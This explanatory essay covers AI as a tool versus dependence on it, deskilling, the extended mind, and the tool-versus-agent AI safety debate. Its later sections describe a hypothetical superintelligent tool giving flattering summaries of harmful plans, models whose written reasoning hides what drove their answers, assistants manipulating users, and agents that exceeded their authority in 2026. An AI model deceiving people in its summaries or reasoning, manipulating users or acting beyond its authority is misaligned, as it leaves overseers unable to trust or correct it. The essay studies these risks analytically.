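# Using AI as a tool: human augmentation, dependence and loss of skill

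## What separates using AI as a tool from depending on it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft letters, translate, suggest diagnoses, plan routes and write computer code. People who use them often work better or faster than they would alone. Researchers in psychology, education and medicine also ask what happens to users' own knowledge and skill when a machine regularly does part of the thinking. The question is older than computers. It matters for one proposal for living with capable AI, which is to keep intelligence in the objects and services around people, so that they can use it when a task calls for it and stop afterwards. That proposal assumes that people can still manage without it.

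### Tools, agents and their users

Augmentation means using technology to extend what a person can do while the person still directs and judges the work. A novelist who runs a spelling checker over a chapter and decides which corrections to accept is augmenting her writing. In automation, the machine does the task on its own. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an article on AI in medicine, places clinical tasks on a continuum between the two.

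How an AI system behaves partly determines whether someone uses it as a tool or depends on it. Tool-like AI acts only when asked, returns something the user can inspect, and leaves the decision and the action to the user. For example, a tenant who gets a letter from her landlord in a language she reads poorly might paste it into a translation app, read the result and decide what to reply. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without approval for each one. If the tenant told an agent to sort out her lease, it might translate the letter, look up the local rent rules, write to the landlord and book a viewing of another flat before she saw any of it. The same model can work either way, depending on how much it is allowed to do between human decisions.

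A person depends on a tool when, without it, they are unable or unwilling to try to do a task they have taken on. A driver who has promised to collect a friend from across town, but stays at home because her phone battery is dead, depends on the phone's navigation. She might well have found the way if she had set out, so unwillingness to try can make someone dependent even if they still have the skill. A neighbour who never drives doesn't depend on navigation in this way because he hasn't taken on such a task.

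People can become dependent on AI even when it works purely as a tool. A pocket calculator acts only when someone presses the keys, shows its result and makes no decisions, yet a shop assistant may struggle to do sums without one. *Tools that Enrich Us*, by the blogger morphenius, compares the calculator with the abacus. Someone learning the abacus works directly with the structure of arithmetic and in time can calculate without the beads, whereas a calculator takes in numbers and returns an answer, and the user's mental arithmetic fades. The way people use a tool also matters. Morphenius does sums mentally and then checks them with a calculator, which keeps the skill in practice.

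### Handing over the task and handing over the practice

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when a person gives part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define the term more broadly, as physical action that changes the mental demands of a task. Their definition covers tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture as well as setting a reminder on a phone.

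Everyone has to offload some mental work, and most offloading does no harm. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) argues that it becomes a problem when people outsource work they need to do themselves in order to learn or judge. His examples are summarising, comparing and criticising, which researchers normally do to build their understanding. *The generative paradox* (2026) uses the term "generative substitution" for cases where AI production replaces human work that would have built or maintained a skill. A student can have a chatbot store her references without losing useful practice, but she may lose it if the chatbot also writes her summaries.

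The effect of depending on AI differs according to whether the person already had the skill. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, as when an adult who used to add up restaurant bills in her head finds she no longer can after years of using a phone calculator. Failure to acquire skill is never learning it because the tool did the practice that would have built it. Medical writers often call this never-skilling, and BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) likens it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. The comparison refers to trainee doctors who see the AI's list of possible diagnoses before making their own. Deskilling is probably easier to notice. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that earlier assessments showed the person to be competent, so a decline stands out, and that restoring the practice is, at least in principle, a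 simple remedy. Someone who never learned the skill has no earlier record for comparison.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, as when a driver follows her navigation device past a sign that says the road is closed. *AI as Teammate* connects this habit to deskilling. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but repeated delegation wears away the person's own skill at the task. Someone who uses faulty output uncritically may also learn the machine's mistakes, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes as mis-skilling.

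Some trust in external aids is sensible. In a thought experiment, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man named Otto who relies on his notebook as other people rely on memory, without checking what he reads there. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that chatbots do not deserve this automatic acceptance. Otto wrote his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot composes a new answer each time, and that answer may read well and be wrong.

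### Effects with a technology and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) introduced a distinction that fits the present debate. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person is using it, and effects *of* a technology are changes in the person that remain when they work without it. In *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, Salomon (1998) gave the example of a piano student who plays more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, which is an effect with the metronome, and who afterwards has a better general sense of rhythm, which is an effect of it.

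The later effect need not be a loss, and with the metronome it is a gain. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) notes that studies of unassisted work after AI assistance have produced mixed results. Salomon and colleagues argued that the effects during use and the effects afterward both depend on the user's mindful engagement. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) gives some support for the claim about effects during use. It describes students who used word processors mostly to correct spelling and get a clean printout, even though the software made it easy to restructure a whole essay.

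Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the tool. A rise in assisted performance does not by itself show that the person has learned. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) accuse education research of treating such a rise as evidence of learning. Their example is a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 69 earlier studies of ChatGPT and similar systems. It was meant to measure student learning and reported an improvement in academic performance of 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Yan and colleagues think the figure probably reflects immediate success at the task. They compare it to cramming, where a student does well in the test next morning but cannot use the material later.

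Perkins would have objected to judging skill only by unaided performance. He contrasted the "person-solo", stripped of all aids, with the "person-plus", the person together with notebooks, instruments and colleagues. If a student can quickly find an idea in her well-organised notes on the Norman Conquest, he asked, why should it matter whether the idea is in her head or in the notebook? He thought schools tested the person-solo far too much, given that hardly anyone works that way in later life. This is a fair objection to treating unaided skill as the only real skill, but it assumes that people can reach their aids, and they can't when a notebook is lost or a service goes down.

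### The removal test

Measuring a tool's effect on a person's skill requires taking the tool away and comparing that person with a similar person who never had it. In an invented example, Mara and Jonas are trainee translators of similar ability. Mara works with an AI system for a term, and Jonas works without one. At the end, Mara scores 90 out of 100 with the system and 60 without it, while Jonas scores 70.

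The effect with the tool is Mara's assisted score minus Jonas's score:

90 − 70 = +20

The effect of the tool is Mara's score after removal minus Jonas's score:

60 − 70 = −10

The gain and the loss are separate quantities, and neither can be calculated from the other. An employer who saw only Mara's assisted translations would record the gain of 20 but could not detect the loss of 10. Someone who watched her fall from 90 to 60 might overstate the loss as 30. Of those 30 points, 20 are the help she no longer has, and she would lose that help when any useful tool was taken away, even one that had taught her something.

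In these invented cases, the comparison with Jonas lets us distinguish using AI as a tool from depending on it. Mara's score from before the term adds one more piece of information.

| What happened to Mara | Before | With AI | After removal | Jonas | Effect with | Effect of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lost skill she had | 70 | 90 | 60 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| She learned less than she would have | 45 | 90 | 60 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
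| The AI made no lasting difference | 45 | 90 | 70 | 70 | +20 | 0 |
| The AI taught her something extra | 45 | 90 | 78 | 70 | +20 | +8 |

The top row shows deskilling. The row below it shows failure to acquire skill, which is easy to overlook because Mara has improved by 15 points and may feel that the term went well. What she missed becomes clear only when her score is compared with Jonas's 70.

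Real studies have to approximate this because no two trainees are alike. Researchers use groups and, where they can, assign people to them at random. When a study withdraws the assistant and tests people straight away, a poor result may partly reflect lower motivation or the sudden change in conditions, as Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) caution in *When AI performs, what remains?*. A second test some weeks later gives a better idea of what has lasted. Since dependence includes unwillingness, it helps to count how many people gave up as well as how many got the answer right. The test covers only the skill in question. If the AI saved Mara an hour a day and she spent that hour learning contract law, a translation exam would not measure what she learned.

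The usual productivity study compares someone who has AI, like Mara, with someone who doesn't, like Jonas, so it can show only how AI affects performance while people are using it. To find out how using AI affects what people can do without it, an experiment also needs a round without AI. The results of the two rounds can differ. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants beat a never-assisted group while they had AI but showed no reliable advantage without it.

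### When dependence matters

Failing the removal test is not in itself a reason to worry. Few people could make their own paper, and it would be odd to call them impaired. Similarly, Perkins thought that handing over decisions was often one of the most powerful moves available to people. Someone assembling a stereo does best to follow the printed directions, and people write contracts so that they won't have to rely on their judgment later. He was more careful about learners, for whom he wrote that everything depends on how wise the support is and whether they eventually get the chance to develop the abilities it has been standing in for.

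Dependence starts to matter when the tool can fail, especially if it fails at a bad moment. In the invented scores, if all tasks count equally and the AI is available for a share *p* of them, Mara's average is 90*p* + 60(1 − *p*), which exceeds Jonas's 70 when *p* is above one third. Most services work far more than a third of the time, so by this rough measure she should accept the loss of skill. But the average doesn't account for when the failures happen. A walker whose phone dies loses a few minutes on a familiar street but may lose a great deal more on a mountain in fog. This is why Riva and colleagues suggest that organisations choose which competences to preserve by their strategic importance and by how much harm their loss would do when the system fails.

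Unaided skill also matters when somebody has to check the output. Anyone can see whether a sheet of paper is fit to write on, but only a person who knows both languages will catch a wrong clause that reads smoothly in a translated contract. Mara therefore needs her unaided skill even while the AI is working. If that skill declines far enough, her assisted score may fall too, because she will miss errors she would once have corrected. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, argues in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that society should treat some skills as "non-negotiable", among them verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. Such skills matter more with agents, which leave more work to check and fewer natural points at which to check it. Riva and colleagues suspect that the abilities people need to supervise and correct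 such systems may be among the first to erode.

Finally, some people value a skill for itself. morphenius, who loves mathematics, had wondered why exponential growth and circular rotation are so closely related, a puzzle that would normally have taken days or weeks to work out. A chatbot supplied the key insight at once. morphenius was pleased but also uneasy, because the slow struggle had been a large part of the pleasure and, according to the essay, part of what made the understanding last. Scoring the finished answer would not measure that loss. The removal test also can't determine which skills deserve protection for this reason, since people differ, and the same person may differ from one activity to the next. morphenius, for example, refuses to let AI do any of the writing but is content to let it make the pictures.

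## What is the proposal to spread intelligence through our surroundings?

The proposal to keep intelligence in the objects and services around people combines three claims:

- Competence belongs to a person together with their surroundings, and not to the person alone.
- People can put some of that competence into objects and services.
- A person calls on those objects and services when a task needs them, and puts them down afterwards.

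A pharmacist at work fits this description. Her shop has labelled drawers, reference books and a computer that warns her about dangerous drug combinations, so she can fill prescriptions there that she couldn't safely fill from memory. She consults the computer when a patient brings in an unusual combination, and she leaves it at the shop when she goes home.

The proposal doesn't seem to come from a single text. Its parts come from computing pioneers of the 1960s, an anthropologist who studied sailors, a laboratory that filled offices with small computers, and philosophers of mind. These writers weren't defending the claims as a set, and some who supplied one claim wrote things that count against another.

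### Competence beyond the individual

Douglas Engelbart gave an early and detailed version of the claim about competence in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute. He argued that anyone who gets by in modern society is already heavily augmented by physical objects, by language, which supplies concepts to think with, and by methods such as procedures and rules of thumb. Training makes all of these usable. He treated the trained person and these aids as one system and wanted engineers to improve the system as a whole.

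Engelbart used writing a memo as an example. Someone can plan and compose a short memo in her head, and needs equipment only to print it and send it out. For a long memo, she writes drafts, moves passages around and revises her plan, so even the planning happens partly on paper. Engelbart thought that nearly everything in an ordinary day's work mixes human and external steps like this. He at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal, but later accepted it. In his account, the extra intelligence belongs to the whole system, and he did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence.

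To show how much a tool contributes, Engelbart made a pencil harder to use by fastening it to a brick, then wrote out the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives the time for each way of writing the sentence, from which the speeds can easily be calculated.

| Way of writing the seven words | Time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | 60 |
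| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds | 21 |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds | 6 |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large letters | 42 seconds | 10 |

The brick made handwriting more than three times slower, though the writer knew just as much as before. This was more a demonstration than an experiment, since it used only one sentence and a writer with no practice at moving bricks. Practice would presumably have reduced the time. The demonstration also measured only performance while using the brick, not how years of writing with one would affect a person.

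Engelbart guessed that people in a civilisation with nothing better than brick-pencils would keep different records, write out fewer long arguments and perhaps give up on difficult ideas sooner. He used the demonstration to support a broader hypothesis that the ways people can handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. He claimed only "a little intuitive substantiation" for it, which seems fair. If the hypothesis is right, a new tool changes its user as well as the user's output, and the change need not be an improvement.

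For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he called the *Palau*, work out the ship's position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read off each one's bearing, which is its direction as a compass angle. They telephoned the bearings to a recorder, who wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship lay where the lines crossed. A few minutes later the team repeated the process. No single sailor carried out the whole calculation, and some of it took place in the instruments and on the chart.

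Hutchins doubted that such tools amplify anyone's intelligence. He thought they replace a hard problem with an easier one. Under the navigators' three-minute rule, for instance, a ship's speed in knots is the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes, so a ship that covers 1,500 yards in that time is making 15 knots. The rule works because a knot is one nautical mile, or about 2,000 yards, an hour, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so each knot of speed carries the ship about 100 yards. A sailor using the rule measures a distance and drops two zeros, which gives him the right speed without any practice in the underlying arithmetic.

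Hutchins also saw part of the system break down. As the *Palau* was entering harbour, its gyrocompass failed, which had let the sailors read bearings from true north. They could then measure only a landmark's angle from the ship's bow. For every sighting they had to add the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections, one for the ship's own magnetism and one for the difference between magnetic and true north. At first they were slow and made mistakes, but they gradually found a way to divide up the calculations that worked, without anyone planning it. They recovered because some of them knew the arithmetic that the gyrocompass normally made unnecessary. A system's competence can therefore depend on knowledge that its individual members rarely use.

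Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, extended the claim to society. His 2016 essay, *Extended Intelligence*, described intelligence as distributed across networks of people and machines. He wanted researchers to treat AI as an addition to those networks rather than as a separate mind competing with humans. This is an attractive way to think about AI, but an individual has less control over a network than over a tool such as a pencil, because other people rely on the network too. For example, a sailor can't put away the chart while everyone else is steering by it.

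### Competence in objects and services

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) gave a practical reason for handing mental work to machines. He tracked his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours converting the results and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical labour was manageable.

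He studied only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. Some of the 85 per cent, such as plotting points on a graph, was probably drudgery. But deciding how to make six experiments comparable is close to the comparing and criticising that Adhikari thinks researchers need to do themselves. Someone who had a machine do it would save time but might understand the experiments less well.

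Licklider wanted a shared service to do the clerical work, because a computer in 1960 was too fast and too costly to sit idle while one person thought. He pictured "thinking centers", ten or fifteen years away, that would combine a library with a computer. Fast lines would connect the centres, and users would reach them over leased wires and split the cost. Internet chatbots today have much the same arrangement, in which many users share a remote machine.

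Engelbart imagined that engineers a few generations earlier had invented a look-up device cheap enough for almost everyone and light enough to carry. Publishers would sell cartridges for it, each able to hold an unabridged dictionary, and a practised user could call up a one-paragraph definition in under three seconds. He wondered how people's vocabularies would develop, how schools would change, and how much more complicated organisations could become if every member could look up the rules immediately. Most people now carry a far more powerful device, and teachers still debate the questions he raised.

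Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted to fill rooms with computers. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he described three sizes of networked machine that his laboratory was building: tabs like sticky notes, pads like sheets of paper, and boards like blackboards. He expected an ordinary room to contain more than a hundred tabs. Nobody would own a particular pad, and people would use whichever was nearest, as they do with scrap paper. He compared the spread of computers to that of electric motors. Early factories drove all their machines from a single engine, but motors later became so small and cheap that a car contained more than twenty, which its driver had no reason to think about.

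### Calling on it and putting it down

Licklider wanted people to direct the work by setting the goals, forming the hypotheses and judging the results. They would also handle rare situations that the program had no routine for, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He also saw that people can't use a tool whenever they need it if it takes a week to produce a result. With the computers of his day, a commander would formulate a problem, spend the next day with a programmer, and get a long sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle had ended.

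Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for the ability to choose which smaller processes to use and when. Someone writing a long memo uses it when she decides she has gathered enough material to start drafting. An AI agent that plans its own steps takes over this part of the job too.

Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* applies a similar division to present systems. It describes language models as extensions of an understanding that people have already built into language, and it says that the people who build AI systems can't hand their responsibility over to a model. But holding people responsible for a result doesn't ensure that they still have the skill to check it.

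These early writers give less support to the idea of putting the tool down. Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, using the example of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, which can't eat without the tree. He meant this as an example of a thriving partnership, but it is also one in which neither partner can manage alone. He contrasted it with what J. D. North had earlier called "mechanically extended man", in which machine parts merely extend a person's arm or eye. In this respect, the proposal to pick AI up and put it down is closer to North's idea than to Licklider's.

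Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last for ever either. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he guessed that the fruitful period before then might last ten years or five hundred. He disliked the way some large control systems already combined people and machines. Engineers had automated everything they could and left the rest to the operators, who were there more to help the machine than to get help from it.

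Weiser wanted people to use computers without noticing, much as they take in a street sign without deliberately reading it. This raises a separate difficulty, because people can't decide to stop using something they never noticed they had started using. In his sketch of an ordinary day in the future, an alarm clock senses that a woman called Sal is waking and asks whether she wants coffee. Sal can still say no, but a designer who wanted to save her the trouble of answering could have the coffee made without asking her.

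Yvonne Rogers, who studies how people interact with computers, objected to this direction in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006). Weiser's followers had tried to build surroundings that detect what people want and do it for them. Rogers argued that progress had been modest, partly because it is very hard to infer someone's intentions from sensor data. She also thought the aim was wrong, because surroundings that act for people make them passive. She wanted designers to give up on proactive computers and instead build technology that encourages people to be proactive and draws them further into what they are doing.

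One of her examples was the Ambient Wood, a project in which children explored a patch of woodland, using handheld probes to measure light and moisture. They couldn't have made these measurements with their own senses, but they interpreted the readings themselves, discussing what they meant for the plants and animals living there. This fits the proposal well, since a child chose where to point the probe and could stop at any time.

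Surroundings that always required this much involvement would be tiring to live in. Few people want to think about their central heating every evening, and a thermostat that works automatically suits them well. Rogers drew her examples from play and learning, scientific work and attempts to change habits, where people gain something from taking part, so her objection to Weiser is much stronger for those activities than for household chores.

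### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers made a bolder claim than Engelbart or Hutchins, that an object outside the body can literally be part of someone's mind. They began with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. According to figures they took from the researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, a player needs about a second to turn a shape through 90 degrees in her imagination, but only about three tenths of a second to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players therefore often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if we would call this turning part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also do so when it happens on the screen. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

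Clark and Chalmers then applied the principle to memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and sets off. Inga, whose memory is good, hears about it too, remembers the address and sets off. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

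They didn't think that every object a person consults becomes part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because of how he uses it:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses whatever he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

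They were less sure that the condition about past endorsement was necessary.

Other philosophers disagree. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that an object doesn't become part of a person's thinking just by being connected to it. They joked that, on Clark's view, a pencil would think that two and two make four because it is connected to a mathematician. Robert Rupert prefers a more modest view, that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily on things outside it.

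The proposal for AI requires only that people can do more in suitable surroundings. Rupert's reading and Clark's both allow for that, so the proposal doesn't depend on which of them is right. The full extended mind thesis would not fit the proposal well. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he is hardly ever without it, so an assistant that someone regularly puts down would be a weaker candidate. If a device did qualify, taking it away would harm the person in something like the way damage to her memory would, as Clark and Chalmers recognised.

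They also saw no difference in principle between a device outside the skull and one inside it, and in one version of the Tetris example a brain implant turns the shapes. The difference matters a great deal to people deciding how to live with AI. Someone who doubts her phone's advice can switch it off, show the screen to a friend or buy another phone. An implant takes surgery to put in and to take out, and its user depends on the maker for as long as it stays in. Second Sight, an American company, stopped supporting its retinal implants when it ran into financial trouble, and Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that its customers still had the obsolete hardware in their eyes. An implant may still be the better choice for some people. Patients with paralysis have moved a cursor using electrodes in the brain, and a device they must first pick up may be no use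 to them.

### Chatbots and Otto's notebook

A chatbot on a phone meets some of the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. A heavy user has it with her all day and gets answers within seconds, unless there is an outage or her subscription ends. It fails the condition of automatic endorsement, because its answers need checking. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a chatbot used carefully is "consulted, not extended". They cite research from 2024 in which language models mostly gave their confidence as 80 to 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better at this, but a user would still need evidence of that before she stopped checking.

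Clark and Chalmers's conditions describe how a person treats an object, and they don't require the object to be accurate. A user who believes everything a chatbot tells her is more like Otto than a user who checks its answers is, so automation bias would bring her closer to having an extended mind. So whether AI has become part of someone's mind is a poor guide to whether she is using it well.

Some systems are more like the notebook than others. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents and passes the relevant extracts to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Margondai and colleagues report that Clark, Paul Smart and Robert Clowes see a structural convergence between these systems and the extended mind. If the store consists of a user's own notes, she once endorsed the extracts the search finds, just as Otto endorsed his entries, but not the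 new sentences the model writes from them. She can trust the extracts more readily than the summary, provided the system shows her both.

Margondai and colleagues think "AI extender" is a better description of a chatbot, because it doesn't imply automatic trust. The term comes from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as something outside a person that helps them think, and without which they lose all of the benefit it gave, or more.

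We can use the removal test to apply this definition. Mara, the trainee translator, scored 90 with her AI system, while Jonas scored 70 without one. If Mara scores 70 once the system is removed, she has lost its whole benefit. If she scores 60, she has lost more than she gained from it. The system is an extender in both cases. If she scores 78 because it taught her something, she has kept part of the benefit, so the system has acted partly as a tutor and doesn't fit the definition.

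Unlike a notebook or a calculator, AI extenders also adapt to the people who use them. A writing assistant that has learned a user's style can save her more time than a generic one. But Margondai and colleagues list manipulation through the extender among the risks, along with dependency and loss of skill. The owner of an adaptive assistant could have it steer Otto towards a museum that has paid for the visit, which his notebook can't do, though it may be out of date. Otto's habit of automatic trust would make this manipulation easy.

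Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that worries about AI, like Plato's about writing, tend to overlook this. One of his more encouraging examples is the board game Go. After the program AlphaGo beat leading players in 2016 and 2017, human professionals began to play better and more original moves. They play their matches without a computer's help, so the improvement is what Salomon and colleagues call an effect *of* the technology. But Go professionals study a program's moves for a living and are tested without it in every match, whereas most people who have a chatbot draft their emails don't study its writing and aren't tested without it.

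Clark wants people to get better at judging which AI systems to rely on, for what and how far, rather than trusting AI as Otto trusts his notebook. He calls for habits of "extended cognitive hygiene". Judging a system takes some knowledge of the subject, as checking a translated contract does.

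## Why keep AI a tool instead of letting it act for us?

Clark's advice to judge which AI systems to rely on assumes that people get the chance to judge. A tool gives them that chance with every answer, whereas an agent may already have acted by the time they look. Advocates of tool-like AI give four main reasons for preferring it:

- Users see a result before it has any effect.
- The system needs no goals of its own.
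- A person stays responsible for what happens.
- Workers keep their bargaining power.

Someone can accept any of these and reject the others.

Much of the debate goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute. This small research group feared that a very capable AI would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked a safer design. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but doesn't act to maximise anything. It shows the driver a route, which she can follow or ignore.

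Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries out the action, while a tool reports the calculation, with the likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky pointed out that some systems could work either way. For example, IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could act as an agent by speaking its answer or as a tool by listing its best candidates with a score for each.

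### Seeing the result first

A driver who looks at a route before setting off may notice that it goes through an underpass she knows is flooded. She can check the route because it is short and she knows some of the roads. If she misses a mistake, she will probably lose a few minutes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied on LessWrong in June 2012. The forum's entry *Tool AI* summarises his view that tool AI raises similar problems of technical specification and safety. In one of his examples, an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A user could read the whole sequence and still not know what the protein would do in a patient. Asking for the AI's reasons might not help, since they could be as unreadable as a chess computer's full reason for a move, which is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

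Armstrong developed the objection for a superintelligent tool, one far more capable than any person. Its best plan for ending human suffering might be to run an algorithm, fund a laboratory and email a politician. Nobody could tell from these steps whether the plan would cure everyone or kill everyone, so people would have to trust the tool's summary. If its designers had scored summaries by whether people would later approve of them, a flattering summary of a terrible plan could score well. Choosing the best summary from a list wouldn't solve this, because people wouldn't know what plan each one described.

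Armstrong did find one advantage in having people carry out the plan. If a plan consisted of killing people one after another, an agent could start on it, but people following a tool's instructions would presumably stop after the first death or two. A tool that ranked plans by their chance of success would therefore never propose this one, but it would favour plans that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late. He concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, but not by much.

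One reader replied that Karnofsky probably had in mind a less powerful system whose reasoning people could inspect. This was a better answer in 2012 than it is now. Engineers can follow a route planner's method, but a language model computes its output using billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Models can write out their reasoning, but the text may be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models practice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and almost never mentioned the pattern when explaining their answers.

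The engineer Eric Drexler offered a stronger reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He suggested using separately built AI systems to look for faults in each proposal. A deceptive plan would then succeed only if several systems, built for different purposes, cooperated in the deception. These checks should catch many bad plans, though systems trained on the same data may miss the same faults.

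Most of what people ask AI for today is easy to check, more like the route than the DNA sequence. A user can read a draft email in a minute and knows what she wanted it to say. For such tasks, seeing the result first is a good reason to keep AI a tool, but this reason gets weaker as the output gets harder to understand and mistakes get harder to reverse.

### The price of waiting for approval

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, agents will displace them because they are faster and cheaper. A firm that pays someone to approve each step will lose business to one that doesn't. Yudkowsky had noted that a lot of software already acts without human approval. For example, a car's stability control activates during a skid, when asking the driver for permission would be useless.

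A little arithmetic shows how much a human check can limit speed. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes by hand, of which a person must always spend 20 reading and deciding. If AI does the remaining work ten times faster, the job takes 20 + 8 = 28 minutes, so it is about 3.6 times faster overall. With an infinitely fast AI it would still take 20 minutes. In general, if a share *h* of the work must stay with a person and the AI does the rest *k* times faster, then

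speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, human attention has become the bottleneck, according to a study of its own workforce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. On this figure, an agent that never had to wait would finish in about a fifth of the time. The gain would be smaller for an employee who runs several agents at once and answers them in turn.

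But speed isn't worth the same in every task. Let *e* be the chance that an action is wrong, *d* the chance that a person checking it would notice, *L* the loss if it goes ahead and *c* the cost of checking. On average, a check pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a shop's AI issues £40 refunds, one in a hundred is wrong, and a checker notices half the mistakes. Checking then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × £40, or 20p, per refund, which is less than the checker's time costs. At the same error rates, checking a £40,000 house deposit saves an average of £200. So Gwern's argument is persuasive for refunds but much less so for deposits.

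It is also a prediction about what people will buy, and it doesn't show that they will be better off. A firm that skips a check gets all the savings, while its customers may bear some of any resulting loss. People who want AI kept as a tool can accept the prediction and treat it as a reason for regulation.

### Doing without goals

A route planner suggests a route but does nothing to make the driver take it. If she turns left instead, it plans a new route from wherever she is. Karnofsky hoped that much more capable AI could work the same way, which would spare its designers the hard problem of giving a machine the right goals.

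Drexler described an economy built on this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would replace the single general agent, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents while another designed engine parts. Some would help engineers develop new services, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single system having plans for the world.

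*Cyborgism* (2023), a LessWrong post by Nicholas Kees and a writer known as janus, applied a similar idea to individual researchers. Kees and janus wanted the language model to remain a predictor of text while the human supplied the goals and long-range planning. Their main example was Loom, a program in which the model offers several continuations of a passage. The writer picks one, edits it or returns to an earlier branch, and the model continues from there. They argued that only the human would be steering, but this overstates the human's control, because the model determines which branches the writer can choose from. If the model offers five gloomy endings, she can pick the least gloomy but may not think of a cheerful one.

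A tool with no goals of its own could still encourage people to depend on it, even if nobody designed it to. Armstrong noticed that almost any plan would work better with a superintelligent AI overseeing it. A tool that ranks plans by their effectiveness would therefore tend to favour those that bring people back to it for more advice.

Gwern doubted that tools could keep up with AIs that can act, even at giving advice, because systems learn better when they can act. For example, an AI learning to read medical scans needs fewer labels from doctors if it can choose to have them label the scans it is least certain how to classify. He made the same point about deciding which experiment to run or how long to think about a problem. Drexler's account suggests that developers could address this by letting systems experiment during development and then releasing a product that does only its limited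 task.

AI companies have departed from the approach Drexler described. They train general models partly by rewarding them for completing long tasks, then offer the same model as both a chatbot and an agent. Some agents exceeded their authority in 2026. If a model has developed a tendency to do this, confining it to a chat window limits the damage but doesn't remove the tendency.

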